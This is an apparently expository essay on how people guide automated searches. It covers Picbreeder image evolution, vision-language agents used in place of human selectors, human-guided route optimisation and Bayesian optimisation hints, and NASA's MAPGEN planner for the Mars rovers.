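Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's own algorithm could rediscover six of its pictures without people. They replaced the user with a formula that scored each candidate by how closely its pixels matched the target picture. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

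| Target | Generations when users first bred it | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even when the program reproduced the users' crescent, its networks were needlessly large, averaging about 20 functions and 26 connections, while the users' network had 7 of each. The scoring formula could still guide a search, since 19 of 20 runs reached the simplest target when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network layout and left only the weights to find.

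Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the pictures leading to a target often don't resemble it. The eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye, so a formula that rewards resemblance discards them. They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would discard the necessary ancestors even more reliably. They conclude that making a picture the target prevents the search from finding it.

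That conclusion goes too far, because the test doesn't show that people beat the program at reaching a given target. Users weren't trying to breed a skull and could succeed with any picture they liked, while the program had to reach one picture chosen in advance. Users saw only 1,110 candidates along the skull's line of descent and each run could examine 4.5 million, but comparing those numbers is misleading because the skull was one lucky line among thousands. Woolley and Stanley think it virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch.

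Woolley and Stanley anticipate part of this objection by arguing that Picbreeder's real result is its steady supply of interesting pictures rather than any particular one. That seems right, but testing it would require an automatic search that also had no target, and the 2011 experiment did not include one.

Later work narrows the conclusion further. Earle and colleagues note that evolution does better at these targets when it also seeks diversity, and that gradient descent on a network with a fixed layout works well. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. Like the evolutionary search, it compares pixels with the target. Resemblance to the target can therefore be a good guide for gradient descent but a bad one for a search that makes random changes and keeps the best results.

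The case for diversity is easier to judge in mazes, where success is clearly defined. A method called novelty search ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quanta Magazine reports that novelty search bred a robot controller that reached the exit in 39 of 40 attempts, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) then added a person, who picked promising robots and could ask the program for novel descendants of them. This combination beat novelty search alone by a factor of three to four and was eight to ten times faster in elapsed time. This experiment is better evidence than the skull or the car that human bias can help, because it includes unguided runs with the same goal. Mazes may suit people unusually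 well, though, because a person can often recognise a promising route at a glance.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent can train a network to draw the same skull, but that network is different inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took the network that Picbreeder users had bred and rearranged it into regular layers without changing its calculations. They did this because gradient descent had failed in all three attempts on the original layout. They then gave a second network the new layout, started it with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. After 100,000 training steps, the two skulls looked identical.

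Every function in these networks outputs a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built its skull. In the human-bred network, symmetry appears early, and different functions correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves form a symmetrical picture only at the final layer. Changing a single weight in the human-bred network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while doing so in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

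A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the human-bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, while weight changes in the trained copy alter the stem, body and colour together.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of half a skull, in several disconnected places, and entangled because parts that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce this disorder, including in large language models, and that the disorder may make models worse at generalising, creating and learning.

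The comparison shows that two networks can behave identically and still differ greatly in how easily someone could modify them, and that a tidy network for the skull exists even though gradient descent didn't find it. It does not show that human choice made the network tidy. The human-bred network started small and grew, descended from networks that drew other pictures, and changed through random mutation. The trained network was full-sized from the start and was trained only on the finished skull. Any of these differences could matter. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the absence of a fixed target matters most, partly because of the bloated networks in Woolley and Stanley's test, but they say they don't fully understand the cause.

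The three pictures are also among the site's most notable, so their networks may be unusually tidy. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) looked at Picbreeder networks more widely in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*. They found many that were more modular and hierarchical than chance would predict, but they also show one in which single mutations produced few useful changes. Tidy networks seem to have been common on the site, but not universal.

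The argument is weaker still when extended to language models. A network trained on one fixed skull gets no examples of the mouth opening, so nothing in its training rewards keeping the mouth separate, but a language model is trained on many variations of most ideas. Kumar and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early language model, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets such sums right, but correct answers alone can't show whether its calculations have become unified or more training data has merely hidden the disorder.

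### Models in place of the users

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. An agent looked at a sample of 100 published pictures, chose one to branch or started afresh, and then selected parents from 15 candidates at a time. After 20 generations it had to publish something. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

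The researchers measured how well the best picture in the archive matched each of 1,824 everyday nouns. They also measured variety by picking 100 pictures as unlike one another as possible and calculating how far the rest of the archive extended beyond them. They calculated variety separately for the pictures' appearance and for captions that a model wrote for them. Higher scores mean better matches or more variety.

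| Who chose | Match to nouns | Visual variety | Caption variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Nobody (random choices throughout) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Model, memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model, memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
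| Model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

With default settings, the model closed about three quarters of the gap between random choices and people in making pictures that matched nouns, but only about 3% of the gap in visual variety. The agents also repeatedly branched from the same few pictures. People made larger changes between publications. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a model's line reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

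Memory had an uneven effect. By default, the agent saw the current step and the one before it. Without that earlier step, it often published duplicates, but remembering ten steps was no better, and several of those archives filled up with pictures of drink cans seen from above. Variety recovered when the agent remembered the whole session, but in those runs the researchers also told it not to publish anything redundant, so the instruction may have caused the improvement.

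A few random selections helped, apparently by getting the agent away from its favourites. When half or more of the selections were random, the pictures matched the nouns less well.

To imitate a crowd, Earle and colleagues gave the agents different personalities, each described in a sentence. Ten personalities added little variety. One agent, told it was looking for the red of terracotta clay, filled its part of the archive with plain swatches of colour. A thousand personalities raised visual variety most of the way to the human level and caption variety slightly above it. But noisy, unrecognisable patterns made up 10–20% of the pictures in the archives with many personalities. The researchers suspect that these patterns fool the models, so the caption score probably overstates the variety a person would see.

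The comparison with people is also indirect. The agents had instructions to breed pictures resembling familiar objects, whereas Picbreeder's users had no common goal. The experiment therefore replaced people with models and added a shared goal at the same time, so some of the sameness may come from that instruction rather than from the models' own biases. Human users could also browse more of the archive and stop whenever they liked.

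Replacing a tired human judge with an agent that doesn't tire won't necessarily keep a search going. Before their main experiments, Earle and colleagues let the agents decide when to publish. The agents published quickly and ended their sessions, so the researchers imposed 20 generations. With full memory, the agents also cost about a dollar a picture, or around $10,000 for an archive of about 10,000 pictures.

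Running more copies of the same model doesn't fix a bias they all share. On Picbreeder, the next user might want something different, but thousands of sessions with one model can keep choosing the same kinds of images. A newer model may not help either. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and got stuck on mushroom-like shapes.

On this evidence, a model is a more promising substitute for a person in judging whether a picture looks like a skull than in choosing which odd shape to evolve for another 20 generations. Even this conclusion rests on scores that other models calculated. Earle and colleagues suggest asking people to judge the archives, which would test whether anyone values the measured variety.

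## People guiding a route optimiser

Around 2000, researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in Massachusetts started the Human-Guided Search project, in which people steered programs that planned delivery routes, laid out diagrams and packed rectangles. Anyone can calculate a score for a delivery schedule, so the researchers could compare guided and unguided searches, which was impossible on Picbreeder because the site had no agreed objective. In one study, they also split the user's job into parts and tested each part separately.

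### Telling the computer what it may move

In the project's first problem, several trucks deliver to 100 customers. Each truck has a limited capacity, and each customer accepts deliveries only at certain times. The goal is to use few trucks and drive a short distance. The program looks for ways to move customers from one route to another. It tries single customers first, then every pair, then every group of three, so it considers more complicated changes the longer it runs.

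The number of possible combinations of moves grows quickly with the number of routes. Suppose ten trucks serve ten customers each. Any of the 100 customers could move to any of nine other routes, which makes 900 single moves and roughly 121 million combinations of three. If the user freezes five of the routes, only 50 customers can move, each to one of four other routes. That leaves 200 single moves and about 1.3 million combinations of three, so a search that would have taken an hour and a half could finish in one minute.

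Users freeze parts of a schedule by setting each customer's mobility to high, medium or low. The program may move only high-mobility customers, and only onto routes that contain no low-mobility customers. A medium-mobility customer stays where it is, but the program can add other customers to its route. In the earlier example with seven stops, the frozen stop had low mobility, and the two that could not swap with each other had medium mobility.

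In the system described in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (Scott, Lesh and Klau, 2001), the user sits at a table with the schedule projected onto it, each truck's route in its own colour. The program has usually already spent hours improving this schedule. Suppose the user notices a half-empty truck passing close to two full ones. She sets the half-empty truck's customers to medium, the full trucks' customers to high and all the others to low, then starts the search. A line of text shows the best improvement found so far. When the figure stops rising, she halts the search, and the program makes the best move it has found. She can then look for another promising area, move a customer by hand or go back to an earlier schedule.

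The first results were encouraging. Klau and colleagues reported in their 2009 survey that, on a set of standard problems, 90 minutes of computing followed by 90 minutes of human guidance produced schedules that needed 11.88 trucks on average. The same program running alone for 20 hours produced schedules that needed 12.06. The guided search saved about one truck for every five or six problems, although the best schedules known from any method averaged 11.5.

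### Focusing, finding and stopping

Scott and colleagues gave three people three separate tasks, because a better final schedule doesn't show which of the user's actions helped. The participants were software professionals and computer-science graduate students, each with at least eight hours' experience with the system.

In the focusing task, each person set the mobilities for ten schedules, and the program searched for up to two minutes within those limits. The researchers compared the results with those of an unfocused search, in which every customer had high mobility. All three people's searches were clearly ahead for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but after two minutes only one person's still were. This is probably because a focused search reaches the more complicated moves sooner, while an unfocused search eventually gets to moves that the user has ruled out.

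The focused searches improved 63% of the schedules and the unfocused ones 50%, but the gap is hard to interpret because the researchers had chosen the schedules so that unfocused search would fail on exactly half. Almost any different search, even one with mobilities set at random, might improve a few of the schedules in that half. The study had no randomly focused searches, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the users' choices and how much from narrowing the search at all. Scott and colleagues say that proving guided search better than automatic search would require testing every automatic way of setting mobilities.

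The finding task tested more directly how well users could spot promising customers. They had to pick out "targets", customers who could be part of a two- or three-customer move that improved the schedule. Ten schedules contained 1,000 customers in total, of whom 109 were targets.

| User | Customers selected | Targets among them | Targets expected from random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 9 | 6 |
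| 2 | 94 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 284 | 26 | 31 |

The usual measure is precision, the share of selected customers who are targets. The three users' average precision was 0.147, compared with 0.109 for random selection. But that average weights each person equally, and the person who selected by far the most customers did worse than chance, so pooling all 435 selections gives a lower figure of 0.122. Only user 2 beat chance by enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. All three missed at least three quarters of the targets. The participants disliked the task. One called it "brutal", and another pointed out that working out the best customer to move is what the computer is good at.

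These results are compatible with the early gains from focusing, because a region can be worth searching even if the user doesn't know which of its customers should move. The program works that out. But in their abstract, Scott and colleagues claim that users can successfully identify promising areas, which is more than this task supports. In their conclusion, they rate people as somewhat less effective at this than at the other two tasks.

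People did best at deciding when to stop the search. In this test they could only halt it before a two-minute limit, not focus it, and the researchers told them to imagine each search as part of an hour's work. Over nine schedules, each person stopped after just under a minute on average. By then the searches had made 74%, 80% and 81% of the improvement available in the full two minutes. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have achieved 68%, and always stopping at 90 seconds would have achieved 80%.

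Two of the three users matched the results of the 90-second rule in about two thirds as much time. They may have done this just by watching the progress report and ending the search when it stopped finding improvements, which a program could also do. A rule such as "stop after 20 seconds without improvement" would have been harder to beat than a fixed time limit, but the study did not include one.

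### How far users agreed, and one who got tired

The three experienced users often focused on different parts of the same schedule. All three gave the same mobility to between 0% and 86% of customers, depending on the schedule, and to 8% or less on six of the ten schedules. If each had assigned mobilities at random, in their own usual proportions, all three would have agreed on about 15% of customers.

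The disagreement was between people, so it doesn't show that any of them was inconsistent. One person looked for trucks with spare capacity, while others looked for overlapping routes whose customers had flexible delivery times. Both approaches are sensible, and they often led to different improvements. Scott and colleagues suggest that groups might do better than individuals, or that one person could try several searches on each schedule. But low agreement also means that the results depend heavily on who takes part, which is a serious problem for a study of three people.

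In a follow-up, two novices had two hours' training and then did about 40 focusing trials each over two days, with better feedback after each trial. Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 was the best improvement any search found for that schedule. After two minutes, the novices' focused searches averaged 0.52 and the unfocused ones 0.40. The novices kept an advantage that two of the three experienced users had lost. This might be due to practice and feedback, or to chance. Again the two people did well on different schedules, and on 58% of the schedules one of them scored at least 0.5 more than the other.

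One novice's results got worse in the last few trials of each day. He said he was tired and that this made the task harder. This resembles the fatigue found in interactive evolution, although choosing mobilities for 100 customers takes more thought than picking a picture. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person on two days, and there was no check on whether the later schedules happened to be more difficult.

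### Ten guided minutes against two and a half hours

The project then switched to tabu search, a stronger method. At each step, it makes the best move available, even if that worsens the result, then temporarily forbids moves that would undo it. In the earlier van example, tabu search could make both swaps that group the far-side customers, even if the first lengthened the route.

*Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) describes a way to let people guide tabu search by having the program use mobilities, the same coloured labels that users set. After moving a customer, the program sets that customer's mobility to medium for a while, so users can learn how the search works from the labels.

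They tested it on two problems. In Delivery, one truck with a limited driving distance must deliver as many packages as possible, choosing from 300 customers. In Crossing, the user rearranges the points of a diagram, within fixed rows, so that fewer of its lines cross. After two to four hours of training, four people guided tabu search on each problem. Each person made five ten-minute attempts, giving 20 guided results per problem. The researchers compared each result with 150 minutes of unguided tabu search on the same problem.

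Unguided search took an average of 61 minutes to match a guided Delivery result and 79 minutes to match a guided Crossing result. The wins and losses at different times show how much the comparison depends on the computing allowed. The average lead below combines the published numbers of wins and losses with their average sizes. A minus sign means the unguided search was ahead.

| Unguided minutes | Delivery: guided wins–losses | Delivery: average guided lead (points) | Crossing: guided wins–losses–ties | Crossing: average guided lead (crossings) |
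|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16–4 | 1.24 | 14–3–3 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 10–10 | 0.02 | 11–6–3 | −0.25 |
| 30 | 10–10 | −0.16 | 11–6–3 | −0.35 |
| 60 | 8–12 | −0.48 | 10–8–2 | −1.15 |
| 150 | 4–16 | −1.02 | 9–9–2 | −2.05 |

With equal time, guidance clearly helped. But by average score, the unguided search had caught up after about 20 minutes on both problems. In half of the Delivery trials it also needed no more than 20 minutes to match the guided result. The averages of 61 and 79 minutes are so much longer because a few guided results were very hard to match, and some remained unmatched when the runs ended. (The published counts fit those averages if the researchers entered 150 minutes for each unmatched result, so the true averages are probably higher still.)

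Both ways of counting are legitimate. The hard-to-match results may matter to someone who needs an exceptionally good answer to one problem, particularly in Crossing, where people still won nine times against 150 minutes of computing. Someone who solves such problems every day and cares about the average would conclude that ten minutes of a trained person's attention helped about as much as ten extra minutes of computing.

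The samples are too small to settle the size of the effect. The 20 Delivery results were not independent, because they came from four people, some participants were consistently better than others, and two people guided each of the ten test problems. If the results had been independent, with even odds of winning each time, 16 or more wins would occur by chance only about six times in a thousand. All the participants were students from selective universities. Klau and colleagues say they wanted to show that some people can guide a search, not that most can.

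### Faster computers and better opponents

A computer 15 times as fast would finish 150 minutes of unguided search in ten minutes. People guiding the search beat the unguided search in 16 of the 20 Delivery trials when both had the same amount of time. With the faster computer, they would win four if the guided results stayed the same.

The guided results would change somewhat too, because the program would search faster between a person's decisions, but the person would still take as long to look and decide. Klau and colleagues noticed that efficient users planned their next attempt while the program worked on the current one, and a faster program leaves less time for that. The 2002 tests ran on a 1,000-megahertz PC, so a 15-fold increase is modest by now. In their 2009 survey, Klau and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether faster algorithms make guidance more or less valuable.

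Better algorithms can also replace guidance. The 2002 experiment included a simpler greedy search, which accepts any improvement it finds. On Delivery, unguided greedy search needed more than 150 minutes on average to match ten minutes of guided greedy search. Unguided tabu search matched those guided results in 29 minutes, so switching to the stronger algorithm gave most of the benefit of guiding the weaker one. People could also guide tabu search and get better results than it produced unguided.

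In a second experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, tried to improve schedules and diagrams on which tabu search had already spent five hours. They had half an hour, while the unguided search ran for ten more hours. People gained slightly more on Delivery (0.60 points against 0.52) and on a factory-scheduling problem (5.67 against 4). On larger Crossing problems, the unguided search gained more on average (2.38 crossings against 2.00) because of one case where it found a much better layout. These averages come from four, six and eight trials respectively.

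On the smaller Crossing diagrams, a set of standard layout programs did better than unguided tabu search. The layout programs averaged 36.6 crossings, while the best unguided tabu setting averaged 37.9 after five minutes. The true minimum was 33.1. Beating an unguided run of the same program therefore shows that guidance improved that program, but not that using a person was the best way to get a better diagram.

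Comparing people with a weak algorithm can exaggerate human skill, as happened with the online physics game Quantum Moves. Players used a simulated beam of light to carry an atom to a target as quickly as possible without spilling it. An earlier paper had reported that players succeeded where purely numerical methods failed. Grønlund (2019), in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, reran the comparison with standard methods. One of them starts with random beam positions, improves them one at a time and repeats until nothing gets better. Each round takes a few seconds on a laptop, and the method beat every player by a wide margin. So did Grønlund's own version of the algorithm that had supposedly lost to the players, which means the reported human advantage had come from a poorly performing program.

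How much people can add also depends on the problem. In a rectangle-packing task, Klau and colleagues report that users took about 15 minutes to get one percentage point closer to the optimum than the program had in two hours, though the users knew what score they had to reach. With a simplified protein-folding problem, users struggled to guide the search at all, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. The record-breaking results on this problem came from an automatic search that used a new kind of move, which the researchers had invented while making the display easier to edit by hand. Watching and steering a search can therefore lead to ideas that improve automatic search.

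### Hints that fade

Based on the focusing results, Scott and colleagues suggested that if a user's focus helps for 40 seconds and then starts to hold the search back, the program could follow that focus strictly at first and relax it over time. They did not build this, but proposed trying it if further tests confirmed the pattern.

Bayesian optimisation, a later method for a different kind of search, gives the idea an exact form. It suits problems in which testing a candidate takes a lot of time or computing power, such as choosing the settings for training a neural network. After each test, the program updates a statistical model of how good the untested candidates might be. It then scores each one by balancing how good it is predicted to be against how much testing it would improve the model, and tests the highest-scoring candidate.

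Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, let the user add a hint about where the best candidate is likely to be. The hint assigns each candidate x a probability π(x), and the program multiplies the candidate's usual score by

π(x)^(β/n)

where n is the number of the current round and β expresses how much the user trusts the hint. As n grows, the exponent β/n shrinks towards zero. Any positive number raised to the power zero is 1, so in the end the hint makes no difference.

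In their experiments, Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of rounds, which is 10 for a search of 100 rounds. Suppose the user considers candidate A ten times as likely as candidate B to be the best. The hint then favours A over B by these factors:

| Round | Exponent | Advantage given to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 billion |
| 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3.16 |
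| 50 | 0.2 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.26 |

The user's hint fades, but at the very start it practically determines the choice. In round 10, the program picks B only if B's usual score is more than ten times A's. By round 100, B's score only has to be 26% higher.

A low mobility is a stricter instruction because it removes moves from the search altogether. Hvarfner and colleagues require every candidate to have a probability above zero, because the formula raises that probability to a positive power. A probability of zero would stay zero, so a candidate that the user had ruled out completely would never come back.

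They also prove that the prior-weighted search's worst-case distance from the best possible result in round n is at most (largest π ÷ smallest π)^(β/n) times that of the ordinary search. With β = 10, the limit in round 100 is 1.26 times if the hint favours its top candidate over its bottom one by 10 to 1, and about four times if it does so by a million to 1. The limit is looser in earlier rounds, so it gives little protection to someone who is confidently wrong and can run only a few.

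In tests with deliberately wrong hints, the search recovered to about the level of ordinary Bayesian optimisation within 100 rounds. Good hints could make it much faster. On one image-recognition task, it did better after four rounds than the ordinary method did after 50. The hint for that task came from published default settings that other people had already tuned, so the speed-up partly reflects their work. Nobody steered these searches while they ran. Hvarfner and colleagues also warn that a user who sets β too high may see improvements only near their original belief, making that belief look better supported than it is.

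The routing users changed their focus every minute or two, whereas this method takes one hint at the start. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, allow new hints during the run, and each hint fades from the time it is given. The program uses its model to compare the suggested region with the area around the best candidate so far, and rejects the hint if the region looks too poor. The paper recommends letting the user overrule the rejection.

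In the researchers' tests, this check greatly reduced the harm from misleading hints on most tasks, but on one task it often failed to recognise them. On two others it was too cautious and at first rejected helpful hints. The researchers generated all the hints artificially, so the tests show how the method handles bad hints but not how often people give them.

Some descriptions of fading hints sound more reassuring than the mathematics justifies. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) advertises a "no-harm guarantee" for a method that treats the expert's preferences as less certain with every round. The guarantee is about what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, so an experimenter with money for 20 tests could still waste most of them on bad advice.

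Real experts did take part in a study of chip manufacturing, where the person's influence ended all at once. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) had engineers and Bayesian optimisation programs search for a recipe to etch a hole of the right shape. They used a simulator but charged what real tests would cost, $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Without human help, the programs beat that cost in only 13 of 300 runs.

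The researchers then gave the programs the best engineer's results up to one of five points, along with the narrower ranges of settings that the engineer recommended. The ranges alone raised a random recipe's chance of success from 0.003% to 0.27%. With the earliest handover, most runs still cost more than the engineer working alone. With the best handover point, the most successful program reduced the typical total cost to $52,000. Later handovers cost more, because the engineer was paying for fine adjustments that the program made more efficiently.

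As in routing, the person is most useful early on, but cheaper computing would not remove this advantage so easily, because the money is spent on tests. The saving also depended on handing over at the right moment, which Kanarik and colleagues found by trying all five handover points on a completed record. They don't yet know how to identify that moment while a project is under way.

Handing over and fading both assume that the program's own results will eventually be a better guide than the person. That is reasonable if the program's objective correctly describes what the person wants. It fails for the dispatcher who sends the van to the clinic first because only one person can sign for the parcels. If the objective doesn't include the signature, more searching won't reveal it, and a program that gradually relaxes the dispatcher's instruction will move the clinic back to a later stop. Such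 an instruction should become a permanent constraint, so the program needs the person's reason for giving it.

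## Planning the Mars rovers' days with MAPGEN

In 2004, NASA's rover teams used a program called MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator) to plan the rovers' days, but they often couldn't find out why it had rejected a change.

### A new plan every Martian day

Two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed at widely separated sites on Mars in January 2004. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe the daily routine from the developers' side in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. The ground team had to write a new plan for each Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, using the latest data from the rover. During the main mission, they had 19.5 hours to get from analysing the data to sending the commands.

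Scientists deliberately asked for more than a rover could do, because they had only rough figures for power and other resources and didn't want to leave any capacity unused. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner then turned the requests into a timetable that obeyed the safety rules, such as never moving the arm while driving. Scientists and engineers reviewed the timetable at an approval meeting, where the operator had to explain and defend it.

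Spacecraft teams had traditionally done this work by hand. APGEN, an editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, let them lay out activities on a timeline and flagged broken rules, but it couldn't repair a plan. EUROPA, an automatic planner from NASA's Ames Research Center, could repair plans. SpaceNews reports that an earlier version had flown on the Deep Space One probe in 1999. MAPGEN combined the two programs. Its developers ruled out a system that takes in goals and returns a finished plan, partly because nobody could write down everything that makes a plan good.

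The idea of sharing the work was still fairly new, and Bresina and colleagues trace it to a 1996 paper by Burstein and McDermott. The preface to ICAPS's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005) describes the field's aim as building joint systems that outperform people or computers alone.

### Activities linked by time

MAPGEN stored the start and end of each activity as unknown times and recorded limits on the gaps between them. If a heater must run for 25 minutes, its end minus its start must equal 25. If two pictures of the sky must be at least 30 minutes apart, the start of the second minus the end of the first must be 30 or more. From limits like these, a program can quickly calculate the earliest and latest possible time for every start and end, and each time within that range belongs to at least one valid timetable. MAPGEN therefore represented a set of valid timetables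 and displayed one of them.

A rule that two activities can't overlap doesn't fit this form, because either activity could go first. MAPGEN chose an order and stored it as another limit. Bresina and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

Suppose a rover is free from 10:00 to 14:00 and has three tasks: grind a patch of rock for 60 minutes, then at some later point photograph that patch for 20, and heat an instrument for 90 at any time. The grinder draws 40 watts, the camera 15 and the heater 35, and the rover can supply 60 watts. Grinding and heating can't overlap because together they need 75 watts, but heating and photographing can because they need only 50. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) reports that all the constraints in the rover application concerned time, so this example treats the power limit as a ban on overlapping. Suppose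 also that the program has put the grinding before the heating.

After an edit, MAPGEN goes through the activities' times one by one. An activity keeps its old time if that time is still possible. If the old time is now too early, MAPGEN moves the activity to the earliest possible time, and if it is too late, to the latest. After each step, the program recalculates the remaining ranges of possible times.

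| Activity | Original plan | Operator drags grinding to 10:45 | Operator reorders, with grinding at 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grind the rock | 10:00–11:00 | 10:45–11:45 | 12:30–13:30 |
| Photograph it | 11:10–11:30 | 11:45–12:05 | 13:30–13:50 |
| Heat the instrument | 11:30–13:00 | 11:45–13:15 | 11:00–12:30 |

When the operator drags the grinding to 10:45, the program moves the picture and the heating to 11:45, which is as little as it can move them. The operator can't drag the grinding past 11:30, because the program has placed the heating after it and the heating has to start by 12:30 to finish in time. If the heating came first, the grinding could start as late as 12:40. The 11:30 limit therefore exists only because of the order the program chose, and MAPGEN's screen didn't show those choices.

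An operator who wanted a different order could use a "super-move", which Bresina and colleagues describe as a small replanning operation. It takes the dragged activity out of the plan, then looks for a valid plan with that activity as close as possible to where the operator drops it. If the operator drops the grinding at 12:30, the heating goes first, half an hour earlier than in the original plan. If the search fails, the plan stays as it was. The super-move is a good tool for an operator who already suspects that a hidden ordering is blocking the change.

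Changing the plan as little as possible protects the operator's earlier work. Someone who has just arranged the rover's morning doesn't want the program to rearrange it to fit in one more picture. The same method let operators sketch a rough timetable and have the program complete it. But the plan closest to the old one may not be the best available.

### Why operators rarely used "plan all"

MAPGEN offered several degrees of automation. "Plan all" built the day's plan from all the requests at once. "Plan selected goals" added only the requests the operator picked, wherever they would fit in the existing plan. "Place selected goals" tried to place a single activity near a time the operator suggested.

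Bresina and colleagues report that "plan all" produced plans with a near-optimal number of scientific observations, which the program could calculate, but that operators rarely used it. The plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. They also didn't account for preferences that nobody had encoded, such as which cuts the scientists would mind least. Early user tests had suggested that people couldn't analyse a fully automatic plan in the time available.

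Operators often used "plan selected goals" instead. They added a few requests, checked and adjusted the result, then added a few more. According to the developers, this led to much the same result as "plan all", but the operator understood it and almost always had a complete plan ready in case time ran out. The routing experiments would have shown no gain from this, because they scored only the finished schedule. The developers published no usage counts for the commands, so "rarely" and "often" are their impressions.

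Bresina and Morris acknowledge that working in steps has a drawback. Each step has to respect the orderings that the program chose in earlier steps, and those can block a later request. To keep the operator from waiting long, MAPGEN also stopped trying to place an activity when the effort exceeded a limit set by the activity's priority. An activity that MAPGEN failed to place might therefore have been possible with different earlier orderings or a longer search.

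### A reading that wouldn't fit

When a request contradicted the plan, MAPGEN could produce a minimal list of limits that couldn't all hold together. During planning, these lists could run to hundreds of entries because they included the sub-steps of large activities and the program's own orderings. Only the developers used them at that stage, for debugging. Operators found such lists useful in a separate tool for entering the scientists' time limits, where the sub-steps and orderings didn't appear. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the project.

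Bresina and Morris work through a real case, using a simplified model of the rover. An operator wanted to add a spectrometer reading that took 8 hours and 39 minutes. It had to come before a second reading of 8 hours and 11 minutes, which had to come before work with a different spectrometer. The program had already set that instrument to switch on before a radio session, which added about 11 minutes. The chain needed 17 hours, but the radio session began less than 12 and a half hours into the plan, so the new reading could not fit.

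It looks as if one of the readings has to go. But the program could just as well have put the switch-on after the radio session. The solution was to take the work with the other spectrometer out of the plan, add the new reading, and then put that work back. It went in after the radio session and the plan lost nothing. (Bresina and Morris write that this made room for both readings before the session, but by their own figures the two readings last almost 17 hours, so the second must have continued past its start.)

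An operator who didn't know about the hidden ordering had no particular reason to try this, and might well have dropped a reading that would have fitted in the plan. People can't usefully steer a plan without seeing the reasons behind it, because they can't tell a real limit from an arbitrary choice that the program would reverse on request. The routing users managed with less explanation because they could see from a running score whether each search had helped. A rover operator whose request had just failed had no such score, and still had to defend the plan at the meeting.

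Bresina and Morris built a version of MAPGEN that explains such failures in two parts. In this case, it first states how late the second reading would have to start to make room for the new one, and then what prevents it from starting that late. It describes the program's own orderings in detail, since operators couldn't see them on the screen, and summarises the rest. The program cuts the conflict from 30 entries to nine before putting it into sentences. The result still takes some work to read because its times are in seconds, so the operator has to convert "31159 after Plan_Start" to 8 hours and 39 minutes.

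The new version also recommends a fix, such as the removal and replacement that worked here. It doesn't test the fix first, so the advice can fail and lead to another explanation. Bresina and Morris argue that the operator learns something about the problem even when the fix fails. They thought a user study would be ideal but difficult, because the few possible participants were busy running missions. Their work is good evidence that operators found refusals puzzling, but it doesn't establish that the new explanations ended the confusion.

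### Requests the program had no way to take

Operators also had no way to state some of their preferences. A scientist could require a measurement between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't add that noon would be best. Operators could tighten and loosen the limits until the program produced an acceptable plan, but Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow and primitive. Operators could pin individual activities in place, but they wanted to tell the program to leave a whole stretch of the day alone, much as the routing users froze part of a schedule.

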